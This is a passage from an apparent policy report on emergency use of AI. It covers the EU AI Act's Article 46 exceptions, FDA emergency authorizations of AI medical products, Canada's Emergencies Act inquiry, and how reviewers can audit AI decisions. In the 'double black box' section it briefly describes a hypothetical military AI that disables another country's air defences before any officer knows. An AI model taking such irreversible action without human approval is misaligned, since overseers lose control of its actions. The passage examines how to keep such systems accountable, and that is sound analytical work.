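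The rules on real-time identification are tighter than Article 46 in other ways. *Recital 35*, on the European Commission's website, says police who act first should keep the use to the absolute minimum and explain why they could not have asked sooner. Countries must report each year the number and results of the requests that approvers decided, and the Commission publishes combined figures, so the public could find out if judges granted every late request. Article 46 requires notice of each permission but not of refusals, and produces no yearly count of either.

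Unlike Article 46, both biometric rules also forbid decisions based solely on the system's output if they have an adverse legal effect on a person. A match may lead police to a suspect, but they need other evidence before making such a decision. This makes a later refusal of approval easier to carry out, because police should have done less based on the match alone.

### What is in force in December 2026

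Article 46 has applied since 2 August 2026, but the duties it allows exceptions from are not yet in force. The duties for high-risk systems on the Act's list were due to begin on the same day. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force less than a week earlier, postponed them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for systems on the list and 2 August 2028 for those connected with regulated products.

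The postponement covers the rules that define a high-risk system, the requirements it must meet, and the duties of its supplier and user. The amendments did not postpone the articles on assessment procedures and emergency exceptions, so those already apply. But until December 2027 no system legally counts as high-risk, and assessors have no binding requirements to test against, so Article 46, the emergency exception, unsurprisingly has no known uses.

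The 48-hour rule for later identification is also postponed until December 2027. The 24-hour rule for real-time identification has applied since February 2025, so it is the only one of the three that can affect police work today.

If an epidemic broke out this winter, the region could start the bed-placement system without requesting permission under Article 46, though it would still have to follow data protection and health law. Systems in use before December 2027 come under the Act's new duties only if their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A system installed in January 2027 could therefore run for three and a half years before the Act required an assessment.

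The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the proposal that led to the amendments, reports that technical standards were late and that countries were slow to designate their national authorities. The second reason for the delay is relevant to Article 46, because those authorities include the ones that would have to judge an unfamiliar system in the first days of a crisis.

The amendments may also have changed who gives approval. The Commission's AI Office alone now supervises many systems whose supplier also makes the underlying general-purpose AI model. If the bed-placement system were one of these, the region might have to ask the AI Office for permission instead of a national authority, though the text of Article 46 doesn't settle this. The Commission could then end up deciding objections to a permission that its own office had granted.

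### Military and national security uses

The Act doesn't apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever uses them. The exclusion therefore covers a private contractor working for an army as well as the army itself. An army could let an AI system choose targets, or assign wounded soldiers to military hospitals, without permission under Article 46.

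The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. If the same system also assigned civilians to ordinary hospitals, the Act would cover that use. But in a war or a major attack by a foreign state, governments would probably describe many of the decisions they handed to AI as matters of national security. Article 46 would therefore be least useful in the crises where governments have most often claimed exceptional powers.

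### When people have already acted on the output

The duty to discard outputs works best for information that nobody has used. Suppose the police use an unassessed system after a bombing to produce a list of forty suspects, and the authority refuses permission the next morning. If no officer has acted on the list, deleting it removes nearly all of its effect. But many outputs in an emergency are instructions that somebody carries out within minutes.

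| Output | What discarding it achieves | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| A list of suspects that nobody has used | Police can no longer consult it | Whatever officers remember |
| An order to close a road | The road can reopen once someone moves the barriers | Ambulances that arrived late |
| An order to shut off a water main | The water can flow again once someone opens the valve | Any harm from hours without water |
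| A decision to send a patient to a distant hospital | Almost nothing, since the patient is already there | The journey, the treatment given or missed, and perhaps a second journey |

A refusal also applies to both good and bad outputs. If the system closed the road because a bridge was about to fail, reopening it would be dangerous even if the system's paperwork was deficient. Someone would have to review each order and reissue the sound ones on human authority. The Act doesn't provide for this step, though officials would surely take it.

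For the bed-placement system, a refusal could come too late to reverse most decisions. If the civil protection agency starts the system on 1 March, requests permission on 8 March and is refused on 22 March, the system will have placed 9,000 patients by then. Only about 3,810 patients are in hospital on any given day, so for more than 5,000 of the 9,000, who will have gone home or died, it will be too late to change where they were placed.

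Most of the patients still in hospital are in beds that the system chose. If each coordinator checks 75 patients a week, reviewing all 3,810 patients would take 51 coordinators a full week. Placing that week's 3,000 new patients by hand would take the usual 120 coordinators. After a refusal, the desk would therefore need 171 coordinators for that week. It employed 120 before the epidemic, and most of them are now in the vaccination centres.

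Deleting the outputs could hurt the patients whom the system had harmed, because investigators would need the record of its placements to prove that it sent people from one village too far from home. Article 26 requires users of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, while Article 46 requires the agency to discard all results and outputs, and the Act has no rule for logs that contain those outputs. Recital 35 specifies which data police must delete and which they may keep after real-time identification, but Recital 130 has no such detail. The most sensible arrangement would be to ban further use of the outputs while an independent body kept a sealed copy.

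Deletion also doesn't remove what the system has learned. If the supplier had retrained it on the placements from early March, those placements would still influence its later decisions, even after everyone had deleted the originals.

A better rule would limit what the system could do before the approver answered. Until then, the bed-placement system might only propose placements, with 40 coordinators staying at the desk to approve them and the other 80 freed for the vaccination centres. A refusal would be much less disruptive, because a person would have agreed to every placement and a third of the staff would still be at the desk. This wouldn't suit a system that must shut a gas valve within seconds, so for such systems the rule could allow only actions that people can reverse, and require the agency to include instructions for reversing them in its request for approval.

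### "Without undue delay"

In the example above, the agency had a week to submit its request. The agency could argue that a week was reasonable while patients were waiting in corridors, and a critic could reply that an official can write a short request in an hour. The Act sets no fixed deadline that would settle the disagreement. Under the 24-hour deadline that applies to real-time identification, the system would have placed about 430 patients before the request was due, instead of 3,000.

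There is some justification for leaving the deadline open. An earthquake may destroy the offices and telephone lines that an agency needs to submit a request, and agencies would soon stop taking a deadline seriously if they all missed it. But the Act requires police to meet a 24-hour deadline even during a terrorist attack, and an agency could send a short notice first and its full reasons later.

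The later stages could add much more time than the request. If the national authority had approved the system on 22 March, another country could object as late as 6 April. If the Commission then took four weeks to decide, its answer would come on 4 May, after about 27,400 placements. The agency wouldn't have missed any deadline, because the procedure's only fixed time limit is the 15 days that other countries have to object.

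A deadline for the approver would help, but the drafters would have to decide what happens if the approver misses it. An overworked authority could let systems through without looking at them if silence counted as approval, but patients would suffer from the delay if it counted as refusal. A compromise would be to lower the level of delegation after, say, ten days without an answer, so that the system could only propose placements until the authority decided.

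### Refusing a system that is already running

A refusal before an agency acts leaves everything as it was, but a refusal after three weeks of use means that 430 patients need a bed the next day and nobody is ready to place them. The authority would know this, and know that newspapers would blame it for the queues. The requirement to stop immediately was probably intended to make refusal a serious threat, but it gives a careful official a strong reason to approve the use.

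The approver's legal test makes this worse. The authority must conclude that the system complies with the Act's requirements, and Article 46 has no separate category for a system that falls short but does more good than harm. The US Food and Drug Administration, by contrast, can weigh benefits against risks in its emergency use authorization. An official who thinks a system is useful but badly documented must either stop it and cause chaos or declare it compliant, as many would. If officials could approve a system with conditions, such as more human checks or a shorter term, they could be honest about its faults.

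One advantage of deciding late is that the authority can see how the system has performed. It could ask coordinators to review a sample of the first week's placements and compare deaths and waiting times with those of the week before. This evidence would be more informative than any supplier's dossier. No authority has yet faced such a request, so it is unknown whether authorities would use the evidence or simply defer to the agency.

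### The case for Article 46

Article 46 is easy to criticise, but some alternatives are worse. If the Act had no exception, an official facing a flood would have to leave a useful system switched off or break the law and hope for forgiveness, as in Gross's model. If the Act suspended all its rules in an emergency, nobody would have to seek approval. Under Article 46, an agency that acts first still has to file a request, naming the system and giving its reasons, with a body that can refuse it.

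That body is also harder for a government to control than a legislature. Hungary's governing parties could extend their own emergency powers because they had the votes. Under Article 46, a government that controlled its market surveillance authority would still have to notify 26 other governments and the Commission, none of which depends on the system to place its patients. Any of them could object, and the Commission could force a withdrawal. They might not object to a regional hospital system, and the notice might contain little information, but they have no stake in prolonging the emergency.

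The duty to finish the assessment may be the most valuable part, because it preserves one of the ordinary steps that an emergency order lets a region skip. The supplier has to complete the assessment even if the epidemic ends first and people have lost interest. A system that failed would lose its temporary permission and have no ordinary permission to replace it.

A system that passed the assessment could stay in use. The assessment tests whether the system meets technical and organisational requirements, but doesn't cover whether people should take the decision back after the crisis. Passing it would replace the temporary permission with an ordinary one that has no link to the epidemic. The emergency permission would have ended as the law provides, but nothing in Article 46 would require the region to reopen the coordinators' desk.

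## FDA emergency use authorization as a model for AI

Article 46 gives officials no honest way to approve an AI system that is useful but badly documented. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides what medicines and medical devices companies may sell, has more freedom. In an emergency, it can give an unapproved product an emergency use authorization (EUA), a temporary permission with conditions. It issued EUAs for at least four AI products during the COVID-19 pandemic.

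### Section 564, step by step

The FDA's power comes from section 564 of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which appears in the U.S. Code under the title *Authorization for medical products for use in emergencies*. The process usually starts when a cabinet secretary determines that there is an emergency, or a significant potential for one. The secretary of health does this for public health, the secretary of homeland security for domestic attacks, and the secretary of defense for military emergencies.

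The health secretary then declares that the circumstances justify emergency authorizations for a type of product. For example, a 2026 declaration in the Federal Register covers drugs for severe pain in military casualties, including those wounded by firearms and explosives. Outside the military, the emergency must involve a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear agent, so a cyberattack on hospitals would not qualify.

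Once the declaration is in force, the FDA may authorize a product if it concludes that:

- the agent can cause a serious or life-threatening disease;
- it is reasonable to believe, on all the available evidence, that the product "may be effective" against that disease;
- the known and potential benefits outweigh the known and potential risks;
- there is no adequate, approved and available alternative.

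The requirement that a product "may be effective" relaxes the usual standard most. According to the FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization of Medical Products and Related Authorities* (2017), it requires less evidence than ordinary approval, and the agency may consider animal and laboratory data as well as clinical trials. A new drug ordinarily needs substantial evidence from well-controlled trials. Moderate-risk medical software usually goes through 510(k) clearance, an easier route in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

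The FDA must then set conditions, as far as the emergency allows. Clinicians and patients must be told that the product has only an emergency authorization, what its risks are and how much about it is unknown. Patients must also be told that they can refuse it. The maker must keep records, and harm must be monitored and reported. The FDA can add further conditions, such as limits on who may use the product.

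An authorization can end in two ways. The FDA can revoke it if the product no longer meets the criteria, if the emergency has passed, or if public health otherwise requires it. The health secretary can also terminate the declaration, which ends every authorization based on it. The secretary must give enough notice for companies to dispose of their products, and patients already using a product may continue if their doctor finds it necessary.

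The law sets no expiry date. It requires periodic reviews but doesn't specify how often. After a year, the government must write to the maker explaining what is preventing ordinary approval and what each side should do to resolve it. The AI Act similarly requires the assessment to be finished, but it doesn't require the regulator to help remove the obstacles.

### Four AI products in the pandemic

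| Product and first authorization | Task | Evidence the FDA cited | Notable condition or limit | Later fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELEFT, May 2020 | Detect a weakly pumping heart from an electrocardiogram | Retrospective and prospective tests, and published studies | Must not replace a heart ultrasound that a patient needs | Its new owner won ordinary clearance in 2023 for a tool that does the same task |
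| CLEWICU, May 2020 | Predict respiratory failure or unstable circulation in intensive care | Retrospective tests and usability tests | The FDA must agree to any change in the software | Ordinary clearance in January 2021, for unstable circulation only |
| COViage, September 2020 | Predict the same two complications in hospital patients | Retrospective data from three hospitals | Only for adults with confirmed COVID-19 | Still on the FDA's emergency list in March 2026 |
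| Tiger Tech armband, March 2021 | Flag possible infection from pulse signals in the arm | Two studies, with 886 people in all | A follow-up study within 12 months | Still on the FDA's emergency list in March 2026 |

CLEWICU, made by the Israeli company CLEW Medical, estimates whether a patient will need a breathing tube or drugs to support circulation within the next eight hours. CLEW Medical's *CLEWICU* (2020), the instructions for users, reports that the system caught 53.7 percent of respiratory failures, but only 4.7 percent of its alerts for them were correct, or about twenty false alarms for each true one. For unstable circulation, it caught 56.9 percent of cases, and 18.5 percent of alerts were correct.

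A week after the authorization, the company asked to correct its performance tables because of errors in the validation testing. The FDA (2020) accepted the new figures within a month. The authorization letter (FDA, 2020) also let hospitals use CLEWICU from the first day on adults without COVID-19, the disease behind the emergency, because it would not have been feasible to make staff separate them from COVID-19 patients.

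CLEW Medical applied for ordinary clearance in March 2020, two months before the emergency authorization, and the FDA granted it in January 2021, according to an agency record. The cleared version no longer predicted respiratory failure, the task at which the earlier version had performed worst. By January 2024 the FDA (2024) had extended the clearance from intensive care to all critical care areas, as hospitals had requested.

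The 2024 clearance relied on records of 11,603 hospital stays and on performance targets set beforehand. The software had to catch at least 60 percent of cases, and at least 10 percent of its alerts had to be correct. The emergency version had missed the 60 percent target. Most alerts from the cleared version are still false, however, and the study didn't test whether patients did better. For this kind of software, ordinary clearance means more data and fixed targets, but much less proof than a new drug is expected to have.

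COViage, from the company Dascena, calculated a patient's risk once per hospital stay from age, gender and five vital signs. The FDA (2020) warned that the result could become less relevant as the patient's condition changed. The *COViage Instructions for Use* gives percentages and margins of error but not the number of patients. The figures for unstable circulation fit a test on about 165 patients, in which about 24 became unstable and COViage caught 17 of those while wrongly flagging 66 others. With so few cases, its true detection rate could have been anywhere from 53 to 89 percent.

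The Tiger Tech armband showed a red or green light to staff screening people who had no fever, for example at the entrance to a school. In the larger study, it gave the right result for 98.6 percent of infected people and 94.5 percent of uninfected people. Even with that accuracy, if 1 percent of the people screened were infected, about 85 percent of red lights would be false. The FDA (2021) therefore required the company to compare 100 red-light and 1,000 green-light results with same-day laboratory tests, and to submit the data in stages over a year.

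The FDA first authorized ELEFT in May 2020, before any of the others, and its current letter dates from 2023 only because the product changed owners (FDA, 2023). The new owner, Anumana, later tested a tool for the same task on 13,960 samples from four health systems. The tool correctly identified 84.5 percent of people with a weak heart and 83.6 percent of those without, according to Innolitics' *Low Ejection Fraction AI-ECG Algorithm*. AI for this task thus went from emergency use in COVID-19 patients to ordinary use in adults at risk of heart failure.

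None of the authorization letters cites a comparison with clinicians working without the software. The FDA could accept this partly because all four products only gave advice. A nurse can check a patient after a false alarm from CLEWICU. If the software had ordered breathing tubes itself, the same error rate would have put about twenty patients through a dangerous procedure for each one who needed it. Letting an AI system act alone may therefore require much stronger evidence than letting it advise.

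### When the authorizations end

The FDA's *Other Medical Device EUAs* (2023) still listed all four products in March 2026. The public health emergency had expired in May 2023, but EUAs depend on a separate declaration. According to the FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization*, the health secretary amended the finding behind the COVID-19 declarations in March 2023 to also cover a significant potential for an emergency. The agency was still publishing notices of COVID-19 device authorizations in January 2026, including *Authorization of Emergency Use of Certain Medical Devices During COVID–19; Availability* (2026).

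On 29 June 2026 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., determined that the circumstances no longer justified emergency use. Respiratory Therapy quotes him as wanting the public to trust that "emergency authorities are temporary and targeted". The declarations for devices end on 26 December 2026, according to the FDA's *FAQs on Emergency Use Authorizations (EUAs) for Medical Devices Related to COVID-19* (2026). The general device declaration will by then have lasted six years and nine months. The declaration for drugs ends on 29 June 2027, according to the FDA's *Emergency Use Authorizations for Drugs and Non-Vaccine Biological Products*.

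The end date also has an exception. If a company has applied for ordinary approval and the FDA has accepted the application for review before 26 December, the agency doesn't intend to object to continued distribution while it decides. This avoids withdrawing a useful device because its review needs a few more weeks. It also means that a product can stay on the market after its emergency authorization ends, before the FDA has found that it meets the ordinary standard.

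### Hydroxychloroquine: a quick exit

The FDA can act much faster when it revokes a single authorization. On 28 March 2020 it authorized the malaria drugs hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine for some hospital patients with COVID-19. The evidence was mainly laboratory results and small, poorly controlled reports, but President Trump had promoted the treatment. The FDA revoked the authorization on 15 June, 79 days later.

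In between, the British RECOVERY trial had randomly assigned 1,542 patients to hydroxychloroquine and 3,132 to usual care. After 28 days, 25.7 percent of the hydroxychloroquine group and 23.5 percent of the usual-care group had died, so there was no sign of a benefit. The FDA also had reports of serious heart problems. It concluded that the drugs were unlikely to work and that their benefits no longer outweighed their risks.

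The trial made this decision much easier because it measured deaths and compared the drug with usual care. The federal agency that sponsored the authorization had no sales to protect and itself asked for the revocation. Most importantly, hospitals had given up nothing to use the drug. They could stop prescribing it immediately and carry on with the same doctors, nurses and beds. The case shows that a regulator can reverse itself even when a president has backed the product, but it doesn't show that hospitals could have stopped so easily if the product had replaced some of their staff.

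Even after the FDA revoked its emergency authorization for hydroxychloroquine, doctors could still legally prescribe the drug for COVID-19 on their own judgment, because it kept its ordinary approval for malaria and lupus.

### How far an AI system resembles a medicine

Section 564 is written for products with a stated use. The bed-placement system mostly fits, since its order can limit it to assigning patients to beds. An AI system that advises a health ministry may not have a single stated use. If officials consult a general-purpose model about vaccine supplies in the morning and school closures in the afternoon, it is hard to know what use the regulator would be authorizing.

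Unlike a tablet, which contains the same dose in every hospital, an AI system depends on the records each hospital supplies, so its performance may vary between hospitals even when its use is fixed. When CLEW Medical limited its test data to 26 of the usual 80 items, its CLEWICU software caught only 25.9 percent of respiratory failures, about half as many as with all 80.

The regulator also needs outcomes it can measure, which for bed placement include waiting times, second transfers and deaths. But patients compete for the same beds, so a good placement for one can mean a worse one for another, and the average may hide which patients did worse. The ministry's adviser is harder to evaluate, because once a country closes its schools, nobody can observe the same epidemic with the schools open.

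A medicine's maker is accountable to the regulator, but injured patients may have less recourse, because a separate US law lets the health secretary protect makers of emergency products from lawsuits except for willful misconduct. Responsibility for an AI system that places patients in hospital beds is more divided. A supplier may build the system on another company's model, hospitals provide the data, and the region decides how much weight to give a long ambulance ride. If patients from one village fare badly, each of these parties can plausibly blame the others.

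The test for alternatives is the part of the FDA model least suited to AI. Under Section 564, a new product is compared only with approved products. CLEWICU passed because no approved device did the same job, although doctors and nurses were already watching for the same complications. If the region used this test, any first AI system for bed placement would pass, because it would not be compared with the coordinators.

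An AI version would therefore have to count people as an alternative. But the FDA treats an alternative as unavailable if there is too little of it to meet the need. Under that rule, the handoff would create its own legal justification, because once the region had sent its coordinators to the vaccination centres, it could truthfully report that no adequate alternative was available. The regulator should instead ask whether enough coordinators could do the work if the region called them back.

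A patient's right to refuse would change too. Someone can decline a drug without affecting anyone else, but a patient who declines a bed still needs one, so the nearest equivalent would be a right to have a coordinator reconsider the placement.

### The dispute over an FDA for AI

*An FDA for Algorithms*, by the legal scholar Andrew Tutt (2017), argues that a federal agency should review the most dangerous algorithms before companies sell them. Tutt reasons that lawsuits come only after the harm, and that it can be very hard to foresee or explain how a complex algorithm will fail. His argument is stronger in an emergency, because a regulator that already reviewed such systems would have staff and test methods ready on the first day.

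Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, doubt that this kind of approval suits the most advanced AI models. They point out that the product is hard to define, that nobody can reliably estimate the probability of some harms, and that many companies share in building and using a model. These objections apply strongly to the ministry's general-purpose adviser, but less so to a bed-placement system with one task and a weekly count of results.

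A more practical objection is that the emergency procedure can make it harder to respond, as it did at the start of the pandemic. When the government declared an emergency for COVID-19 tests in February 2020, hospital laboratories needed an EUA for tests they had developed themselves, which the FDA had generally not reviewed in ordinary times. The official test kits turned out to be faulty, and the FDA took weeks to let qualified laboratories start testing before it had reviewed their applications.

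An emergency use authorization (EUA) lets a product be used without ordinary approval, but much of the software that governments use for decisions needs no approval at all. For that software, an emergency authorization would be an extra obstacle, and officials could avoid it by describing the system as an ordinary purchase. The regulator also could not require the supplier to work towards ordinary approval, as CLEW Medical did, because there would be none to obtain. An AI version would work best where the law already requires approval in ordinary times, as EU law will for high-risk systems from December 2027.

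### What an AI version would need

Regulators have already worked out version control in the most detail. CLEWICU's 2024 clearance includes a plan that lets the company retrain the software without a new application if each new version meets the same minimum targets. The company must test each version on patients from at least three geographically diverse sites, using data that was not used for training, and may not change what the software is for. A similar plan for a bed placement system could allow retraining as the epidemic changed, but would require a new authorization before the system started to discharge patients.

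Each higher level of delegation should require stronger evidence. A test on past records might be enough to let the system propose placements for coordinators to approve. Before the system acts alone, the regulator should see how it has performed on current patients. The supplier and the region would then report outcomes on fixed dates, as Tiger Tech had to. Their reports would include results for remote villages and for patients whom hospitals had to move again.

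The hardest requirement to meet would be a comparison with human decisions. The region could switch the AI system off in half of its districts, as in the earlier one-district trial, and swap the halves after a few weeks. If 4 percent of patients died when coordinators placed them and 3.5 percent when the system did, reliably detecting that difference would take about 45,000 patients by the usual statistical standards, or 15 weeks of placements. The trial would need more of both because whole districts would switch together. A difference in waiting times would probably be detectable much sooner.

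During a crisis, such a trial would keep 60 coordinators placing half of the patients by hand when the vaccination centres also want them. But if the system turned out to be no better than the coordinators, the regulator could revoke its authorization while half of the desk's staff were still placing patients.

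## Mandatory review after the crisis

A mandatory review is a legally required examination of an emergency, held whether or not the government wants one. It usually comes after the emergency, whereas a regulator that revokes an authorization acts while the emergency is still going on. Reviewers may have to find out what happened, hold officials to account and decide which emergency measures should continue. These jobs can conflict, since an official who expects blame has good reason to say little about what went wrong.

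Governments can also order reviews voluntarily, but a review would often embarrass the ministers who decide whether to hold one, and they can wait until the public has lost interest. When the law requires a review, officials know from the first day of the crisis that someone will ask for their records. The Conversation's *Emergencies Act inquiry final report is a reminder* praises Canada's law on these grounds, contrasting it with laws that put flexibility ahead of accountability. Advance notice is even more useful with AI, because much of the evidence will exist only if someone arranges beforehand to save it.

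### Canada's inquiry duty

Canada's Parliament passed the *Emergencies Act* in 1988 to replace the War Measures Act, which governments had abused. Section 63 requires the government to call an inquiry within 60 days of the end of an emergency into what led to the declaration and what officials did under it. The inquiry's report must reach both houses of Parliament within 360 days of the end of the emergency. During the emergency, ten senators or twenty members of the House of Commons can file a motion to revoke the declaration, which their house must take up within three sitting days.

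Both of the inquiry's deadlines run from the end of the emergency, so if Parliament kept agreeing to extend it, nobody would ever have to call an inquiry. When decisions are handed to AI in an emergency, the deadlines should run from the day the system takes over.

The government first used the Act on 14 February 2022. Protesters, many in large trucks, had filled downtown Ottawa for about three weeks, and others had blocked border crossings. Bronskill (2026) recounts in *Supreme Court of Canada to hear federal appeal* that many opposed COVID-19 restrictions. The government banned some public assemblies and directed banks to freeze protesters' accounts. It revoked the declaration nine days later.

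The sixtieth day after that was a Sunday, and the government set up the Public Order Emergency Commission the next day. Its head, the appeal judge Paul Rouleau, had to examine the basis for the declaration and whether the measures were appropriate and effective. The commission went through more than 85,000 documents, interviewed 139 people and heard 76 witnesses, including the prime minister and seven other ministers (Public Order Emergency Commission, 2023). It published more than 2,000 pages on 17 February 2023, one day before the deadline.

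Rouleau concluded that the government had met the Act's very high threshold. But CPAC's *The Commission's Report* (2023) records that he did not find the factual basis "overwhelming" and accepted that reasonable, informed people could disagree with him.

### What the commission could not compel

Section 63 does not give an inquiry the power to demand documents. That power comes from a separate law, the Inquiries Act, and the commission recommended making it part of the Emergencies Act. Without that change, a future government might choose a weaker kind of inquiry.

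Neither law lets an inquiry demand cabinet secrets. The Public Order Emergency Commission's *Report of the Public Inquiry into the 2022 Public Order Emergency* (2023) confirms that the commission saw all the information cabinet had considered, but only because the government agreed to share it. Governments had done so in similar circumstances only three times since Canada's founding in 1867. In its 2024 response to the commission, the Government of Canada refused to promise the same access next time, so a future commission might have to judge a cabinet's decision without seeing the information it was based on.

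The commission also wanted future inquiries to receive documents without national security redactions, and to have an adjudicator who could settle disputes over privileged material. The government promised to study the adjudicator proposal. It responded to the redaction proposal only by noting that an inquiry needs relevant information and that existing privileges apply.

The government also decides what the inquiry examines. Alford (2023), in *The Rouleau Commission's recommendations*, points out that the government ordered the commission to consider "modernization" of the Act, a topic section 63 doesn't mention. The commission recommended consulting the commissioner of any future inquiry about its terms, but the government insisted on leaving them to whoever is in office.

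### The courts reach the opposite conclusion

Before the report came out, Goldenberg had argued that it was not the commissioner's job to rule on whether the government had met the legal threshold. In January 2024, Federal Court judge Richard Mosley ruled in a case brought by civil liberties groups and others that there had been no national emergency to justify using the Act. The Federal Court of Appeal unanimously agreed in January 2026. Its summary, *2026 FCA 6* (2026), adds that the measures infringed freedom of expression and the right against unreasonable searches.

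Much of the disagreement concerns the Act's definition of a security threat, which comes from the law governing Canada's intelligence service and requires serious violence. The appeal court held that economic disruption does not qualify, and it found little hard evidence of violence except at one border blockade, where police had seized firearms. The commission thought the borrowed definition should be removed from the Act.

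The inquiry had also turned up evidence that hurt the government in court. The last memo to the prime minister before the declaration promised a more detailed threat assessment "under separate cover", but the country's top civil servant testified at the inquiry that nobody had provided one in writing. Administrative Law Matters' *Not Such an Emergency* (2026), a blog post whose author had assisted one of the litigants, explains how the court used this testimony. The intelligence service had advised that the Ottawa blockade was not a threat to national security, and cabinet went ahead without a second opinion.

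The government tried to keep such evidence out. Its lawyers argued that the legal decision-maker was the governor general, who acted on cabinet's advice but had received fewer papers than cabinet. The court called it a fiction that a separate body had met and decided, since "no such meeting ever took place".

The Attorney General of Canada complains in the *Applicant's Memorandum of Argument* (2026) that the judges used hindsight to second-guess the government. The complaint has some merit. *FCA upholds 2024 ruling that Liberal government unreasonably invoked Emergencies Act* (Mach, 2026) reports that Mosley himself said he might have agreed to invoke the Act at the time. But the judges didn't need hindsight to notice that a threat assessment was missing, because ministers could have asked for it that day.

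The Supreme Court of Canada agreed in October 2026 to hear the government's appeal. The docket for *Attorney General of Canada, et al. v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026) lists filings scheduled up to May 2027 but no hearing date, so the legality of the nine-day emergency will remain unsettled more than five years after it ended.

### What the review changed

The commission made 56 recommendations, 22 of them about the Emergencies Act, and asked for a public response within a year. The government missed that deadline, according to Lethbridge News Now's *Ottawa late to respond to Emergencies Act commission findings* (2024). When the government did respond, it agreed with many of the ideas but set no dates for amending the Act. The commission had also asked for a committee to follow up on its recommendations, and the government answered that ordinary parliamentary oversight was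 available.

None of the 22 recommendations had become law by June 2026. The only amendment since the report dates from June 2023, and the Library of Parliament traces it to a bill on immigration sanctions. Some practical things did change. For example, the border agency improved security at 11 crossings in response to the blockades.

The inquiry was good at finding facts, and its evidence helped judges hold the government to account. It never had to decide which emergency measures should continue, because they had all ended when the government revoked the declaration. By contrast, if a region kept its bed-placement system running until a review reported, and the review took 360 days as Canada's timetable allows, the system would place about 154,000 more patients in that time.

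### The evidence a review of AI decisions needs

*(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) draws on how American courts oversee agencies that know far more than judges do. A court can check whether an agency gave its true reasons and considered the whole record, even if it can't tell whether the decision was right. Caputo suggests requiring AI systems to give reasons and follow set procedures too. This would help, but the explanation an AI system writes for a placement may not match the computation that produced the placement. Reviewers therefore need to be able to run the system again.

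Reviewers need the inputs exactly as the system received them. Hospitals correct their bed counts and patient records later, so the current database won't show what data the system had on a given night during the crisis. The archive should also hold each output, including any other beds the system ranked.

Reviewers need the exact model version too, along with its settings and instructions. A supplier might update the system every few weeks, and if it runs on the supplier's servers, nobody else can save the old versions, so the contract has to require the supplier to keep them. With the right version, reviewers could take a real case, change only the patient's home village, and see whether the system picks a different hospital. If its answers vary from run to run, they would need to repeat each test many times.

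When a coordinator rejects the system's proposal, the records should show the proposal, what the coordinator chose instead, and why. They should also show how long each approval took. A coordinator who approves 75 placements in five minutes spends an average of four seconds on each, too little time to review it.

### Leaving some decisions with people

Reviewers also have to ask whether people would have done better, which is much harder to answer because each patient goes to only one bed at a time. The override records can't settle it because coordinators mostly change the unusual cases, so the patients they moved already differed from the others. Comparing the epidemic with the year before has a similar flaw, because patients were probably less ill then and hospitals emptier.

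Reviewers could ask coordinators afterwards where they would have sent a sample of patients. Their answers would reveal disagreements, but not who was right, since nobody knows how a patient would have fared in the other bed. The coordinators would also be missing information, because they couldn't phone a head nurse to check on a bed that was free three months earlier.

A better way is to have people keep deciding a random share of cases during the crisis. Suppose the region leaves 5 percent of its 3,000 weekly placements to human coordinators. Those 150 placements would take six coordinators, each handling the usual 25 a week. After ten weeks, reviewers could compare 1,500 human decisions with 28,500 by the system. Because the cases were chosen at random, the two groups of patients should differ only by chance.

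The size of the difference that 1,500 decisions can reveal depends on the outcome measured. If 10 percent of the system's patients had to move to another hospital, the comparison would probably detect a difference of a little over two percentage points. It would probably miss a difference between death rates of 3.5 and 4 percent. Detecting that smaller difference with a 5 percent share would take more than a year and a half.

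The comparison also has to be fair. If the system can claim a bed in a second while a coordinator is still on the telephone, the coordinators will get only the beds the system hasn't taken. The region could avoid this by reserving a random one in twenty free beds for them. The region should also rotate the six coordinators, because a manager would be tempted to keep the best ones at the desk and send the rest to the vaccination centres.

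Assigning a random share of patients to coordinators would show whether they or the system choose better from the beds available. Even a fair comparison of this kind would understate the system's value, because the coordinators' patients also benefit from the beds it frees. Switching the system off in whole districts would show how the region would manage without it. But doing this in half the region would keep 60 coordinators on duty instead of six, so it makes sense to start with the random share and leave the larger trial until the crisis eases.

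### The double black box

Much of this assumes that reviewers can get the records and understand them. Deeks's "double black box", an opaque AI system inside a second box of national security secrecy, casts doubt on both. In Rozenshtein's account, the two boxes together hinder congressional oversight, because Congress depends on the executive for information and its staff lack the expertise to evaluate an AI system even when they have that information.

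In his example, a foreign military AI probes the US electrical grid at 3:47 in the morning. An American system estimates a 99.7 percent probability that this is reconnaissance for a future attack. Within three minutes the system has disabled the other country's air defences, and an officer finds out at 3:51.

A reviewer with a complete log of that night still couldn't tell whether the 99.7 percent figure was reliable. But if the system had given the same figure on 1,000 occasions, about three should have been false alarms, and a reviewer could check how many were. The review therefore needs records of all the system's judgments, including the many that nobody acted on.

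Deeks suggests that Congress regulate the riskiest national security AI much as it regulates covert action, which a president must approve in writing and report to congressional committees. This would make a named person responsible and give a few outsiders access to classified information about the AI, although they may not understand what they find. Rozenshtein would add technical staff for Congress, independent experts for the courts, and audits of companies that sell AI to the government. He warns that officials could use classification to escape the audits. The Canadian commission proposed asking for a designated judge to rule quickly on national security claims, and the Canadian government agreed that this would help.

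Randomly leaving some decisions to humans partly gets around the inner box, because reviewers can discover that the system's patients from one village did worse than the coordinators' patients without knowing how the system ranks beds. This works least well in national security, because leaving 5 percent of cyberattacks to people who are too slow to stop them would mean letting some succeed, and no defence ministry would agree to that.

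### Whether the AI use should end by default

Canada's inquiry made recommendations, but the government didn't act on them, so the law stayed the same. If a review of the bed-placement system worked the same way, the system would keep running if the government did nothing. The law could instead end the system's authority on a fixed date unless the review supported continuing it.

This would give the region and its supplier a strong reason to cooperate, because the supplier would risk its contract if it had lost the March version of its software. By comparison, a government that withholds papers from a Canadian inquiry risks some embarrassment.

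But it would also give the reviewers a lot of power. They would face the same pressure as an authority that refuses approval to a system already in use. Their verdict might also depend on who they were, since the commission and the courts reached opposite conclusions about the same nine days. Part of the decision is a value judgment, such as whether finding beds faster is worth sending more people far from home, and patients can't vote out a panel of experts if they disagree with its choice.

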